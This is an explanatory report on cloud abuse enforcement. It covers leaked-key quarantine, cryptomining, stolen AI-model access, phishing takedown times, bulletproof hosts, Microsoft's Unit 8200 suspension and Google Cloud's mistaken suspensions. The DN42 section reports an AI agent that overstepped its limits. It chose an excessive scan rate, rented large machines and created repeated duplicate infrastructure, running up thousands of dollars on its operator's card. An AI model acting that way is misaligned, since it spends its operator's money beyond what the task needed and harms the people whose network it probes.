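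Unit 42 replaced the quarantine with the key's original broad permissions to see what a thief would do. The thief's software checked which regions and machine types the account could use, opened the network settings and started large virtual machines in several regions. It sent more than 400 commands in seven minutes. The new machines downloaded an encrypted mining program from Google Drive and began mining Monero, a currency designed to hide who receives it.

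Unit 42 concluded that the quarantine would have prevented this attack. However, its researchers watched the thief's account at a mining pool, a service through which miners combine their work and share the proceeds. They counted 474 separate miners between 30 August and 6 October 2023, and believed they were AWS machines that probably belonged to other victims. If so, the thief was getting many keys that AWS had not quarantined.

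In a campaign that began on 2 November 2025, a thief with a powerful stolen key had miners running within 10 minutes of first entry, according to AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*. The thief first looked up how many machines each account was allowed to run, then tested the stolen permissions with a "dry run" option, which reports whether a command would succeed without carrying it out. The test therefore cost nothing and attracted less attention.

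The thief next created dozens of clusters for running containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need. The thief also created 14 groups of virtual machines, each with an initial target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999, and requested expensive GPU machines for some of these groups. When the groups reached their limits, the thief started more machines individually until the account's allowance was used up. AWS sets these allowances, called quotas, in advance, so they limited the damage in this campaign before anyone had detected it.

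To make the miners harder to remove, the thief turned on termination protection, a setting that prevents customers from deleting a machine by accident. AWS will not delete a protected machine until someone turns the setting off, so a customer's clean-up software could fail if it did not do this first. The thief also created a small program that anyone on the internet could call, and a new user with permission to send email, apparently for phishing.

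AWS detected the campaign with GuardDuty, a monitoring service that customers can turn on. GuardDuty checks the addresses a machine contacts against a list of known mining services, since miners have to contact one to get paid. It also looks for unusual use of a key. In this campaign, the commands came from an unfamiliar network and were of a kind the accounts did not normally send. With an optional component, GuardDuty can also recognize the mining program as it runs. A newer feature combines these signals into a single critical alert.

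The response was less automatic than the detection. AWS says it "quickly alerted customers" but does not say how quickly, and it does not report suspending any account or stopping any miner. It advises customers to delete the machines themselves or set up software to do it. Docker Hub, the public library that supplied the thief's containers, removed the malicious package after more than 100,000 downloads.

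AWS may have held back from suspending these accounts because they also ran the customers' legitimate work. Suspending an account would have stopped the miners, but it could also have taken the customer's website offline.

Google Cloud's half-hourly memory scans also look for mining programs, but a miner that started just after one scan could run for nearly half an hour before the next. Google's contract clearly allows it to stop a hijacked project, because it can suspend immediately if it suspects an intruder. A provider that acts on such signals will sometimes mistake an innocent customer for a miner.

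### Stolen access to AI models

AWS sells access to AI models through Bedrock, a service that a thief with the right key can use without starting any machines. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 in a single day. Attackers had extracted keys from one of its virtual machines and used them to send requests to Anthropic's Claude models. The account comes from a LinkedIn post by Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant.

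The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot and expected to spend less than $100. It planned to use Haiku, a cheaper version of Claude, but its keys gave access to everything on Bedrock. AWS had also stopped requiring customers to turn on each model before using it in 2025, so the most expensive models were available by default.

The quarantine policy now blocks requests to Bedrock models, but that would have helped only if AWS had known that the keys were stolen. These keys were taken from inside a machine, there is no indication that they ever appeared on GitHub, and the bill was the first warning of the theft.

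Billing alerts can arrive too late to prevent large losses. AWS's cost data can be up to 24 hours old, and its budget alerts rely on that data. At an even rate, $14,000 a day is nearly $600 an hour, so an alert set at $10 might arrive after almost all of that day's $14,000 had been spent. Customers can also have AWS impose restrictions automatically when they exceed a budget, but these depend on the same delayed data. Truffle Security still recommends a $10 alert because it is free, and found that 90.5% of the accounts with leaked keys had no budget alarm. Such an alert would be more useful against a thief who mined slowly for weeks.

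CloudTrail, AWS's log of commands, is much quicker. It records the start of a virtual machine or a request to a model within minutes, and customers can set an alarm on those records. Schmidt recommends such alarms for large virtual machines. A single request to an AI service is weak evidence of misuse, so the alarm would have to respond to an unusual number of requests or to a model the customer never uses.

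AWS has been improving its cost reporting, but these improvements would not stop a thief. TechTarget's *AWS launches FinOps agent, expands Bedrock cost tracking* (2026) describes an AI agent that investigates unusual spending and traces it to the user responsible. The agent sends its findings to the customer's engineers and makes no changes itself. AWS also began to break down Bedrock costs by user and application, which would make it easier to identify a stolen key after the money had been spent.

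Safer credentials would have limited the cost of the theft. AWS recommends roles for programs that run on its virtual machines, because a role issues temporary credentials that AWS replaces automatically. An intruder on the agency's machine could still have taken the current credentials, but they would have expired. If the agency had limited the credentials to Haiku, the thief could not have used the more expensive models.

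### The DN42 agent

In May 2026, an AI agent ran up a large AWS bill with a key its operator had given it. Lan Tian (2026) describes the incident in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* from the perspective of DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise the techniques used to connect networks on the internet. On 9 May, the agent posted a request to join DN42. It said its user wanted an index of the network and had set a deadline for the following week, when the AWS key would expire.

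The DN42 members suspected that the agent planned a port scan, which tries the numbered entry points of every machine to see which services respond. They told it to read the registration guide. Meanwhile, the agent decided it needed to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case of failure. According to InfoQ's summary, the agent rented five virtual machines with 48 virtual processors each, and other equipment to distribute the traffic. It then submitted the same set-up instructions repeatedly, and AWS created another copy of the equipment each time. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

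Lan Tian writes that the operator shut the agent down after 24 hours, and InfoQ reports that the operator noticed the problem when AWS charged $6,531.30 to a payment card. Neither account mentions AWS intervening while the agent was running. DN42's members had tried to slow the agent with tarpits, which are traps that feed a program endless useless material, and they later banned it from the network, but they had no control over the machines it rented.

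AWS had little reason to intervene. The key was valid, its owner had authorized the agent to use it, and businesses often rent several large machines at once. The repeated copies were wasteful but broke no rule. A complaint from DN42 about unwanted scanning might have given AWS grounds to act, since its agreement covers security risks to third parties, but neither account of the incident mentions such a complaint.

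Schmidt argues that the operator could have prevented the expense by barring the agent's account from starting large machines. AWS would then have refused the agent's first request. This control works however fast the agent is, because nobody has to notice a problem, but the customer has to set it up beforehand.

### Why the quarantine can be automatic

The quarantine needs no human judgement because the evidence is clear. AWS issued the key, so it can match the published string to one user. Hardly anyone except a researcher would publish a working key on purpose, and AWS doesn't need to know who has found it or what they plan to do with it.

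The customer also wants the thief stopped. The thief's spending appears on the customer's bill, but AWS invites victims of leaked keys to ask for a reduction. In the DN42 case, which involved no theft, AWS reduced the charge by 71%, to $1,894. Acting early can therefore save money for both AWS and the customer.

Mistakes also do little harm. The policy restricts only one user, and an administrator can remove it. Unit 42 wrote a tool that did so routinely during its experiment. If AWS quarantined a key by mistake, some of the customer's programs might fail for a few hours, but no machine would shut down and no data would be lost.

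Mining detection meets the first two conditions fairly well, but stopping a miner may mean shutting down a machine the customer needs. Theft of AI model access is harder to recognize. If AWS had blocked every customer whose model use rose a hundredfold in an hour, it would have stopped the thief in the agency's case early, but also cut off any small company whose new chatbot had suddenly become popular.

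The incentives also differ when a criminal rents a server to harm outsiders. A phishing page, for example, uses very little computing power, and the customer paying for it wants it to stay online.

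## Phishing and malware sites: action on reports, and hosts that ignore them

A phishing site is usually a few web pages that imitate a bank's login form and send whatever visitors type to a thief. The automatic checks that catch leaked keys and mining programs do little to detect it, so the host usually learns of it from an abuse report.

### From the report to the shutdown

*Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2007) describes how a fake bank login page is normally reported. A customer who gets an email linking to the page forwards the email to the bank or to a collator, an organization that gathers reports of phishing sites. At PhishTank, the collator studied in the paper, volunteers open the link to check that the page is an imitation. Once they confirm it, the address goes onto blacklists that browsers use to warn visitors.

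The bank, or a takedown company it hired, then tries to get the page removed. Phishers mostly put their pages on hijacked machines, such as a small firm's neglected web server, so the bank writes to the company that hosts or connects the machine. If the phisher registered a domain name, the bank can also ask the registrar, the company that sold the name, to suspend it. An abuse desk employee reads the report and, if convinced, disables the page or disconnects the machine.

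In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured victims' visits to phishing sites over a year. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing organizations detected it nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings peaked seven hours after that. Even a host that removed every site as soon as a report arrived would therefore act nine hours into the average attack.

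The report may also be slow to reach someone who will pursue it. In 2008, competing takedown companies did not share their lists of phishing sites. CircleID (2008) reported that Moore and his co-author found that sites lasted about five days longer when the bank's takedown company did not know about them, and two days longer when it learned of them after someone else had.

Abuse desks receive many reports, and their replies can be hard to use. The Threat Report lists automatic replies with subject lines such as "Action Required" that do not identify the report they answer, which is a problem for anyone who files several a day. The malware-tracking project abuse.ch (2018) suggested that hosts and reporters use the Abuse Reporting Format, a standard layout that software can read.

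Suspending a domain name may not work immediately either, because internet providers keep temporary copies of the records that translate names into network addresses. In 2007, their customers could often still reach a site by name for most of a day after the name was suspended, as long as the machine serving it was still running.

### How long the sites last

Moore and Clayton checked the sites on PhishTank's list twice an hour between February and April 2007, until each page changed or vanished. For 1,695 ordinary phishing sites, the mean lifetime after being reported was about 62 hours and the median about 20. About 57% were gone within a day, but one lasted more than 17 weeks. Moore and Clayton left out sites that had already vanished when they first looked, so their figures overstate how long removal took.

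In 2025, *7 Days Later* found that phishing sites stayed up for a mean of 54 hours and a median of 5.46 hours. Its sample differs from the earlier study's, so the comparison is rough, but typical removals seem to have become much faster, while a minority of sites still last for days or weeks. Google Safe Browsing, a blacklist that browsers use, detected only 18.4% of the sites and took 4.5 days on average to do so. About two-thirds of the sites disappeared because their domain names stopped working, so registrars may have taken down more of them than hosts did. Some phishers may also have abandoned their sites.

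Two other recent studies give very different figures for how long phishing domains last. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that phishing domains were removed from the register an average of 11.5 days after detection, or 23 days for squatted names, which closely resemble a real company's. In *INFERMAL* (2025), domains that the researchers reported to registrars stayed up for an average of 70 minutes. Part of the gap is probably due to what each study measured, because a site can go offline long before its name leaves the register.

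*INFERMAL* also tested whether the researchers' own reports had any effect. The researchers reported 768 domains to 22 registrars and compared them with unreported domains, which stayed up for an average of 61 minutes. The reports evidently made little difference. *INFERMAL* suggests that the registrars already subscribed to lists of phishing sites, or that other people were reporting the same domains. If so, the result shows only that one more report adds little once a site is widely known, not that registrars ignore reports.

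Sites that distribute malware last longer. abuse.ch's URLhaus service automatically reports them to the networks that host them, and in August 2018 it began measuring the time from each report until the file went offline. The average over 38,924 reports was 3 days, 2 hours and 33 minutes. According to Help Net Security's *Most hosting providers take too long to remove malware distribution sites*, the 15 fastest hosts averaged less than 75 minutes, but only 16% of hosts averaged less than six hours, and the slowest took more than 10 days.

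abuse.ch (2019) reported that by January 2019, the three largest Chinese networks on its list were taking more than a month on average to respond. ColoCrossing, an American host, averaged more than 16 days. Response times may be quite different today, but the URLhaus page *Statistics* lists newer figures only as "currently unavailable".

| Study | Sample | What the researchers timed | Mean | Median |
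|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Clayton, 2007 | 1,695 ordinary phishing sites | Report to PhishTank until removal | 61.7 hours | 19.5 hours |
| abuse.ch, 2018 | 38,924 reports of malware sites | Report to the host until the file went offline | 74.6 hours | – |
| *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, 2025 | Phishing domains | Detection until removal from the register | 11.5 days | – |
| *7 Days Later*, 2025 | Phishing sites | Lifespan of the site | 54 hours | 5.5 hours |
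| *INFERMAL*, 2025 | 768 reported phishing domains | Time the domain stayed up | 70 minutes | – |

### Why means and medians differ

A few sites that stay online for weeks can greatly raise the mean lifetime without affecting the median. If nine sites go offline after five hours and a tenth site lasts 20 days, the median is five hours and the mean is 52.5 hours.

Moore and Clayton found that the lifetimes of ordinary phishing sites fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the lifetime follows a bell curve. This pattern tends to appear when an outcome depends on several independent conditions. For a phishing site to be removed, someone has to detect it, the host has to know how to deal with it, and the bank may need contacts in the country concerned. If several of these go badly, a site can last many times longer than a typical one.

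Moore and Clayton modeled site lifetimes, in hours, with a lognormal distribution. They estimated μ, the average of the logarithms, at 3.011 and σ, which measures their spread, at 1.467. The median of this distribution is e^μ, or about 20 hours, and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), or about 60 hours, close to what they measured. The mean is three times the median only because lifetimes vary so much. In *7 Days Later* the mean is ten times the median, so slow removals raise it even more.

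The median better describes a typical site, but the mean is more useful for estimating harm because a site keeps collecting passwords for as long as it stays up. Moore and Clayton estimated that a site had about 18 victims if it was removed within a day of the report, and eight more for each additional day. At that rate, a site that lasted 30 days would have about 250 victims. The estimate is rough because only 20 sites had usable daily statistics, but it implies that even a late removal prevents some thefts.

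### What makes a report succeed

A phishing report is easy to check because an employee of the hosting provider can open the link and see a copy of a bank's website at an address the bank does not own. The employee doesn't have to identify the phisher or search the customer's files. If the phisher has hijacked the customer's machine, the customer probably wants the page gone too.

Phishers can make a report less convincing by spreading an attack over several companies. In 2007, the rock-phish gang accounted for about half of PhishTank's reports. It registered meaningless domain names such as lof80.info and ran relay programs on hijacked machines. These programs fetched fake bank pages from a server elsewhere. An internet provider could see a customer's machine passing on web traffic, and a registrar could see an odd but harmless-looking name. The registrar had to decide whether a stranger's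 report justified breaking its contract with a customer.

The gang's domains lasted 95 hours on average, with a median of 55. When an internet provider disconnected one of the machines, the domains switched to others. A later version of this method, fast-flux, rotated its domains through more than 4,000 addresses and kept them working for an average of 196 hours. Registrars and internet providers seem to have barely coordinated their responses: the daily numbers of domains and machines removed were almost uncorrelated (0.14).

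The hospital in the earlier example would face a similar difficulty, because its report would describe connection attempts from a rented server, and the provider's employee would have no page to open to check it. The hospital could attach its logs, but the employee would have to trust them or compare them with the provider's own traffic records.

Experience helps a host respond faster. Phishers discovered the free web host alice.it in April 2007. It removed none of their sites until early May, but acted much more promptly after that. Registrars selling Hong Kong and Chinese domain names also became faster after a slow first month. Phishers therefore benefit from continually moving to companies that have not dealt with them before.

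Hosts also hesitate to disrupt paying customers. Moore and Clayton tracked phishing sites at five free hosts. On average, the sites at each host lasted less time than ordinary phishing sites elsewhere. At Yahoo, the fastest of the five, half were gone within seven hours of being reported.

How quickly a site is removed also depends on who requests it. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, compared several kinds of internet content and concluded that the requester's incentives mattered more than the legal penalties or the tricks criminals used to obstruct removal. Their 2007 figures are consistent with this. Sites imitating Capital One or NatWest lasted about 12 hours on average, while those imitating Citibank lasted more than four days, though some of the difference may come from where the phishers chose to host them.

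A bank can pay a takedown company for persistence and good contacts. Netcraft, one such company, claims in *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* that its median takedown time for phishing sites is 33 minutes. It attributes this to direct connections with hosts' systems, known contacts, and automatic follow-up when a request stalls. The figure is Netcraft's own, but the explanation is plausible. A small business that emails an abuse desk for the first time has none of these advantages.

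### Hosts that sell their refusal

Repeated reports achieve little if the host has promised its customers that it will ignore complaints. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, defines a bulletproof host as an infrastructure provider that knowingly markets and leases its infrastructure to cybercriminals. These companies ignore victims and do not respond in good faith to court orders. Some demand so much paperwork for each takedown request that it fails.

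Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host, advertised on crime forums. In June 2025 it boasted that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists", according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026). In March 2026 it began selling a protection plan under which, if the police made an official request about a customer's server, Virtualine would move the server to an apparently unrelated shell company and turn it back on.

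Virtualine had a rule against child abuse material. From January 2026, police in Germany, Canada and Australia, a US child protection centre and a victim's lawyer warned it about such material on a forum it hosted. Virtualine had full control of the server and could have enforced its rule, but it chose to keep the forum online and helped its operators build a second site.

Bulletproof hosts often depend on companies that do enforce their rules. CISA observes that they increasingly resell machines and addresses they have rented or stolen from legitimate hosts, data centres and cloud providers, which may not know who the real users are. The legitimate provider can suspend a bulletproof host that is its customer, and may also receive the abuse reports because the addresses belong to it.

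A bulletproof host can get around this by renting under another name. In July 2026, the US sanctioned First VPN Service, which hid ransomware gangs' traffic and rented servers to them. Its administrator used false identities to rent from companies that might have refused him because of earlier complaints, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*. Suspending one of his accounts would have cut off his access to the servers rented through it, but he could have rented more under a new name.

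A host that controls its own network addresses can keep them when it moves. The internet is made up of thousands of networks, most of which have an identifying number that other networks use to direct traffic. CISA warns that a bulletproof host can get a new number in two to five business days and move its existing addresses to it. A company that blocked the old number will then let the host's traffic through again.

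### What followed the sanctions

Aeza Group, a host in St. Petersburg, made such a move in July 2025. On 1 July, the US sanctioned it for serving ransomware gangs and the operators of password-stealing programs. According to US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, the sanctions froze Aeza's property in the US and generally barred Americans from doing business with it. Foreign companies that dealt with Aeza also risked penalties. American networks previously free to keep Aeza as a customer now had to drop it.

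Nine days later, a company called Hypercore received a new network number. On 20 July, Silent Push, a security firm, saw some of Aeza's addresses begin to move to Hypercore's network, which soon held more than 2,100 addresses. Silent Push could not tell whether Aeza had renamed itself or handed the addresses to an ally. The US and Britain later concluded that Hypercore was a front for Aeza and sanctioned it on 19 November.

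Aeza's infrastructure was apparently still in use in October 2026. Qurium, a foundation that investigates online attacks on media, published its findings as *Sanctioned, Still Connected*. *Семь бед — один ребрендинг* (Antipov, 2026) reports that investigators found the infrastructure under new names and that it had grown from 6,400 to 137,000 addresses in four years. Much of that growth may have happened before the sanctions.

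On the day they sanctioned Hypercore, the US and Britain joined Australia in sanctioning Media Land, another Russian host. The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* says the man who ran it had served criminals for almost a decade, including the ransomware gangs LockBit and Black Basta. The Brussels Times' *EU targets Russian-linked cyber attackers, asset freezes coordinated with UK* reports that the EU followed in July 2026, freezing Media Land's assets and barring EU companies from supplying it. Neither announcement reports that any Media Land servers went offline.

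Hosts can also evade sanctions if they learn of them in advance. In May 2025, the EU sanctioned the owners of Stark Industries, a host linked to Russian cyberattacks. The press had reported the plan about 12 days earlier, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025), and the owners moved much of the business to new companies, including WorkTitans in the Netherlands. GreyNoise, which monitors internet traffic, found that the same kinds of scanning and attacks continued from WorkTitans' network with little interruption.

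Police can shut down servers that a host refuses to turn off, if the servers are in their jurisdiction. ITPro's *The Zservers takedown is another big win for law enforcement* reports that in February 2025, after a year-long investigation, Dutch police removed 127 servers belonging to Zservers, a Russian host, from a site in Amsterdam. The US, Britain and Australia had sanctioned Zservers days earlier.

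### Disconnection by other networks

Every host needs at least one other network to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. That upstream network can disconnect a host that ignores complaints, even without access to the host's machines. *Dead Phish* cites three earlier cases, Atrivo, McColo and Pricewert, in which network operators had some success in shutting down providers that served criminals.

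After the EU sanctions, Stark's only remaining connection ran through MIRhosting, a Dutch internet provider, according to Tech Times' *Dutch FIOD Seizes 800 Servers of Bulletproof Hoster Powering Russian Cyberattacks* (2026). MIRhosting could have taken the whole network offline by ending that connection, but it kept carrying the traffic. MIRhosting's founder and another man had taken control of WorkTitans, according to the same report. Dutch investigators arrested both men on 18 May 2026, a year after the sanctions, and seized more than 800 servers. Both face charges of violating EU sanctions, but no court has convicted them.

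An upstream network therefore has the same choice as a host, and may have the same reasons not to act. MIRhosting's own upstream networks could perhaps have cut it off in turn, but that would probably have disconnected its innocent customers too.

Organizations disagree about how much innocent traffic network operators should be willing to block. The topDNS Initiative's *topDNS Report Monthly Analysis for ISPs February 2026* (2026) found malware concentrated in a few large hosting networks and argued that action against whole networks would be efficient. CISA is more cautious because criminals often spread their servers over several networks, making up only a small part of each, and blocking an entire network could then affect many legitimate users. A large network may well contain both the most malware and the most innocent customers, so the concentration of malware does not settle how much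 innocent traffic to block.

CISA recommends keeping a high-confidence list of malicious IP addresses and deciding case by case whether to block one address, a range or a whole network. It says companies should record why they made each block, give people a way to challenge it, and remove addresses from the list when a legitimate user takes them over. It also advises internet providers to check new customers' identities, to make it harder for bulletproof hosts to rent from them.

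If a network keeps offending, CISA suggests that internet providers all block its malicious address ranges for an agreed period, such as 90 days. They would then ask the network or its upstream provider to confirm that it had removed the abusive customers, and would repeat the block if it had not. CISA also wants providers to write these rules into their contracts for exchanging traffic. Upstream networks would then owe one another a duty to act, whereas AWS's customer agreement only permits AWS to act. The guidance is voluntary, and a provider like MIRhosting might not sign such a contract.

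CISA hopes that these measures will push some criminals towards legitimate providers, which respond to complaints. There is already some sign of pressure on bulletproof hosts. In October 2026, Help Net Security cited a count of 50 that had lost their network numbers within 12 months. However, a host can get a new number in less than a week, so some of the 50 may still be operating.

On 28 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had seized Virtualine's main domain. Dutch police also took dozens of its servers from a data centre in Limburg, which took hundreds of virtual servers offline and gave police data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*. Within hours, Virtualine said in a letter on a second domain that it could rebrand and build a new website in a day or less. Computer Crime Research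 Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026) reports that TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments, warned that customers might still be able to reach the remaining servers. Parts of a related network stayed online, but far fewer outside networks had a route to it, which usually means a host is in serious trouble.

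## Late and mistaken suspensions: Microsoft in 2025, Google Cloud in 2026

The large cloud companies enforce their rules, but they sometimes act far too late or against the wrong customer. Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit in September 2025, about three years after the unit reportedly began storing intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Google Cloud has shut down legitimate customers, often without warning.

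### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli military. Its commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021, and Nadella agreed to give the unit a separate area within Azure for "sensitive workloads", according to Tech Times' *Microsoft Removes Israel General Manager After Azure Stored 200 Million Hours* (2026). Microsoft says Nadella did not know that the unit intended to store civilians' calls.

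By 2022, the unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Leaked documents showed that Azure held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, mostly in the Netherlands. Tech Times puts this at 200 million hours of audio, but The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* (2026) notes that some of the data may have belonged to other units. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that officers used the calls to prepare airstrikes.

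Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military once, and announced in May 2025 that the internal and external review had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI products to harm people in Gaza.

On 6 August, the Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on the stored calls, relying on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) opened a formal review under the law firm Covington & Burling and said that its standard terms prohibited this kind of use.

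A senior Microsoft executive wrote to the Israeli defence ministry about the findings late in the week before 25 September, according to Guardian extracts published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. On 25 September, seven weeks after the Guardian's report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services.

Israel may already have moved the data by then. Reporter.gr's *Η Microsoft διέκοψε την πρόσβαση του Ισραήλ σε υπηρεσίες cloud* reports that it left the EU immediately after the August article. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer it to AWS, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. If those reports are right, Microsoft withdrew its services from the unit without stopping the surveillance.

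### Evidence without reading the files

Smith writes in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence came from the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Microsoft did not open the ministry's files. The business records supported parts of the Guardian's account, in particular the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

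A cloud provider can tell from billing records that a military customer is storing an enormous amount of data, but not whether the files are phone calls or drone footage. Microsoft needed outsiders to explain what the records meant, and Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain under its privacy commitments.

The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reports that the completed review confirmed the September findings, again without anyone examining the files, so Microsoft still hasn't verified what the unit stored. Its published terms let it act on a suspected violation, although the ministry may have had a different contract.

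Microsoft's employees in Israel might have been able to report the problem earlier. According to Tech Times, the investigation found that managers there had not been fully open with headquarters about how defence customers used Azure. The head of the subsidiary and several managers left in May 2026, but Microsoft's official summary does not mention the departures. When a company suspends a large customer, the employees who know that customer best may also lose the most.

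Microsoft has since announced an anonymous channel for reporting concerns and stricter reviews before it signs contracts with security agencies. The channel could help with the problem in Israel because employees could use it without going through local managers.

### What Microsoft left running

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including storage and AI services, but kept the ministry as a customer and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* reported in May 2026 that the ministry was expected to try to renew important Microsoft contracts later that year, probably on a smaller scale. It also reported that some Israeli defence systems had moved to Amazon and Google.

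Smith explained the decision, and how Microsoft had reached it, by saying that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country and that it protects its customers' privacy. He wrote that Microsoft, as a company, decides what to offer its customers, and he did not claim any public authority. According to Tech Times, storing the data in the EU also exposed Microsoft to legal risk. Ireland's data regulator has since received a complaint.

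Some critics thought Microsoft had done too little. Employees had protested against its work with the Israeli military, and The New Arab reports that a dozen lost their jobs or faced arrest. The EFF, a digital rights group, called the September decision a positive step. It had also asked Amazon for information, and complained that Amazon had not acknowledged the request.

The restrictions also drew criticism for the harm they caused. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (2026) reports that they were complicating the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. He asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors were using as evidence. This account is second-hand, but the problem is plausible, because a suspension can cut off investigators' access to evidence as well as a customer's access to its data.

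### How Google warns customers and hears appeals

Google Cloud relies on software to find most violations. According to Google's *Policy violations FAQ*, its algorithms take into account the kinds of resources legitimate customers normally use, the customer's own history and the typical behaviour of malicious projects. When the software flags a project, Google normally emails the project's owner a warning that describes the problem and how to fix it.

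The owner is supposed to fix the problem and submit an appeal through the Google Cloud console, the website where customers manage their projects. An employee reviews the appeal and replies within two business days. The owner can appeal a suspension the same way.

Google concedes that its algorithms flag legitimate behaviour as malicious "in extremely rare instances". An owner whose project was harmless can appeal by sending a business justification, but an owner who appeals on a Friday may have to wait until Tuesday for even a prompt answer.

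The procedure depends on what Google has suspended. When an entire Google account is suspended, including services such as Gmail, Google Cloud notifies the user by text message or at a secondary email address, if it has those details on file. When a billing account is suspended, Google may ask for documents or a verification code.

According to Google Cloud's *Verify Your Payment Information*, verification documents can include government-issued photo identification and a copy of the payment card or a bank statement. After Google lifts a billing suspension, the customer may have to restart some services manually.

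### Railway

Railway runs software for about three million users, partly on its own machines and partly on machines rented from Google Cloud and AWS. It is therefore both a compute provider and a customer of larger ones. Railway says it spends about $2 million a month with Google (The Stack, 2026).

On 19 May 2026, Google suspended Railway's production account in an automated action that affected many accounts. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), who work for Railway, write in *Incident Report* that Google contacted none of the customers individually beforehand. Their timeline is slightly inconsistent, because it dates the suspension to 22:20 UTC but has Railway's monitoring detecting failures at 22:10 and its engineers identifying the suspension at 22:19.

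Railway filed an urgent support ticket at 22:22 and contacted its account manager at Google. Google restored access to the account at 22:29, so the suspension lasted between 9 and 19 minutes. The outage lasted about eight hours because lifting the suspension did not restart Railway's machines. All of Railway's disks were ready again by 23:54, and its network recovered at about 01:30. Railway then brought its users' programs back in stages.

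Programs on Railway's own machines and on AWS kept running, but the system that supplied their locations to Railway's network was on Google Cloud. The network's saved copies of those locations began to expire at 22:35, and visitors then got error messages when they tried to reach programs that were still running. At the worst point, nobody could reach any program on Railway.

Users could not retrieve their database backups either, because Railway's website and API were offline, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). Railway accepted responsibility for depending heavily on one provider and decided to use Google Cloud only as a backup.

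Google has not publicly explained the suspension. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Google had detected a surge in abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had already warned the affected customers. This conflicts with Railway's version of events, unless Google sent the warning to an address that Railway did not monitor.

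Railway maintains that Google suspended it incorrectly. Since Railway runs other people's programs, some of its users may have been mining, and Google may have shut down the whole provider because of a few of them, but this is speculation.

### Smaller customers

Google froze every project in a small organization's Google Cloud account on 31 March 2026, after an employee tested OpenClaw, an AI agent. The employee described the incident in *WORD OF CAUTION* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum. The agent ran on a rented server and used Google's Gemini model through the organization's account. The employee tried it for about two hours and planned to delete it the next morning, but Google froze the projects before then.

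Google froze the account without warning and without first restricting the agent's access to Gemini. The same account held the organization's marketing database and its backups. The organization paid for support, but the staff told it to wait for the appeal. The account was still frozen six days later.

The employee admits breaking Google's terms, so the suspension was not a false positive. Google had already restricted other customers who used OpenClaw to reach Gemini, citing "malicious usage" and a decline in service quality, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users*. Still, Google could probably have stopped this agent by blocking one project or one key, much as AWS quarantines a leaked key without closing the account.

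*Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (Ayer, 2025) describes the suspensions of Ayer's company, SSLMate, which had apparently done nothing wrong. SSLMate manages security certificates for websites and used Google Cloud mainly to connect to its customers' accounts. Google suspended it in 2024 and again on 24 and 31 October 2025, each time without warning him.

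In 2024, Google's support staff insisted that Ayer write from the email address on the account, but Google had disabled that address and his message bounced. They also asked for his project IDs, which he could not look up because he was locked out of the console.

After the third suspension, Ayer appealed on a Friday. On Sunday, Google notified him by automated email that it had suspended the rest of his access. Google restored most of the projects on Monday, shortly after his blog post reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. It never told him what had triggered any of the suspensions, so he could not address the cause.

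Harrison (2019), a hobbyist, describes the same problem in *Project repeatedly suspended*. In January 2019 he was paying Google to run a long series of computations, which Google apparently mistook for cryptocurrency mining. He appealed and got the project back after two days, but Google suspended it again a week later. This happened four times. Support staff could not tell him the reason, but assured him that it would not happen again.

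Harrison's project shows why mining is hard to identify from the outside. His program processed one batch of data for an hour or two, then restarted and fetched another, so it may have kept a processor busy for days, as a miner does.

### Why most suspensions can be mistakes

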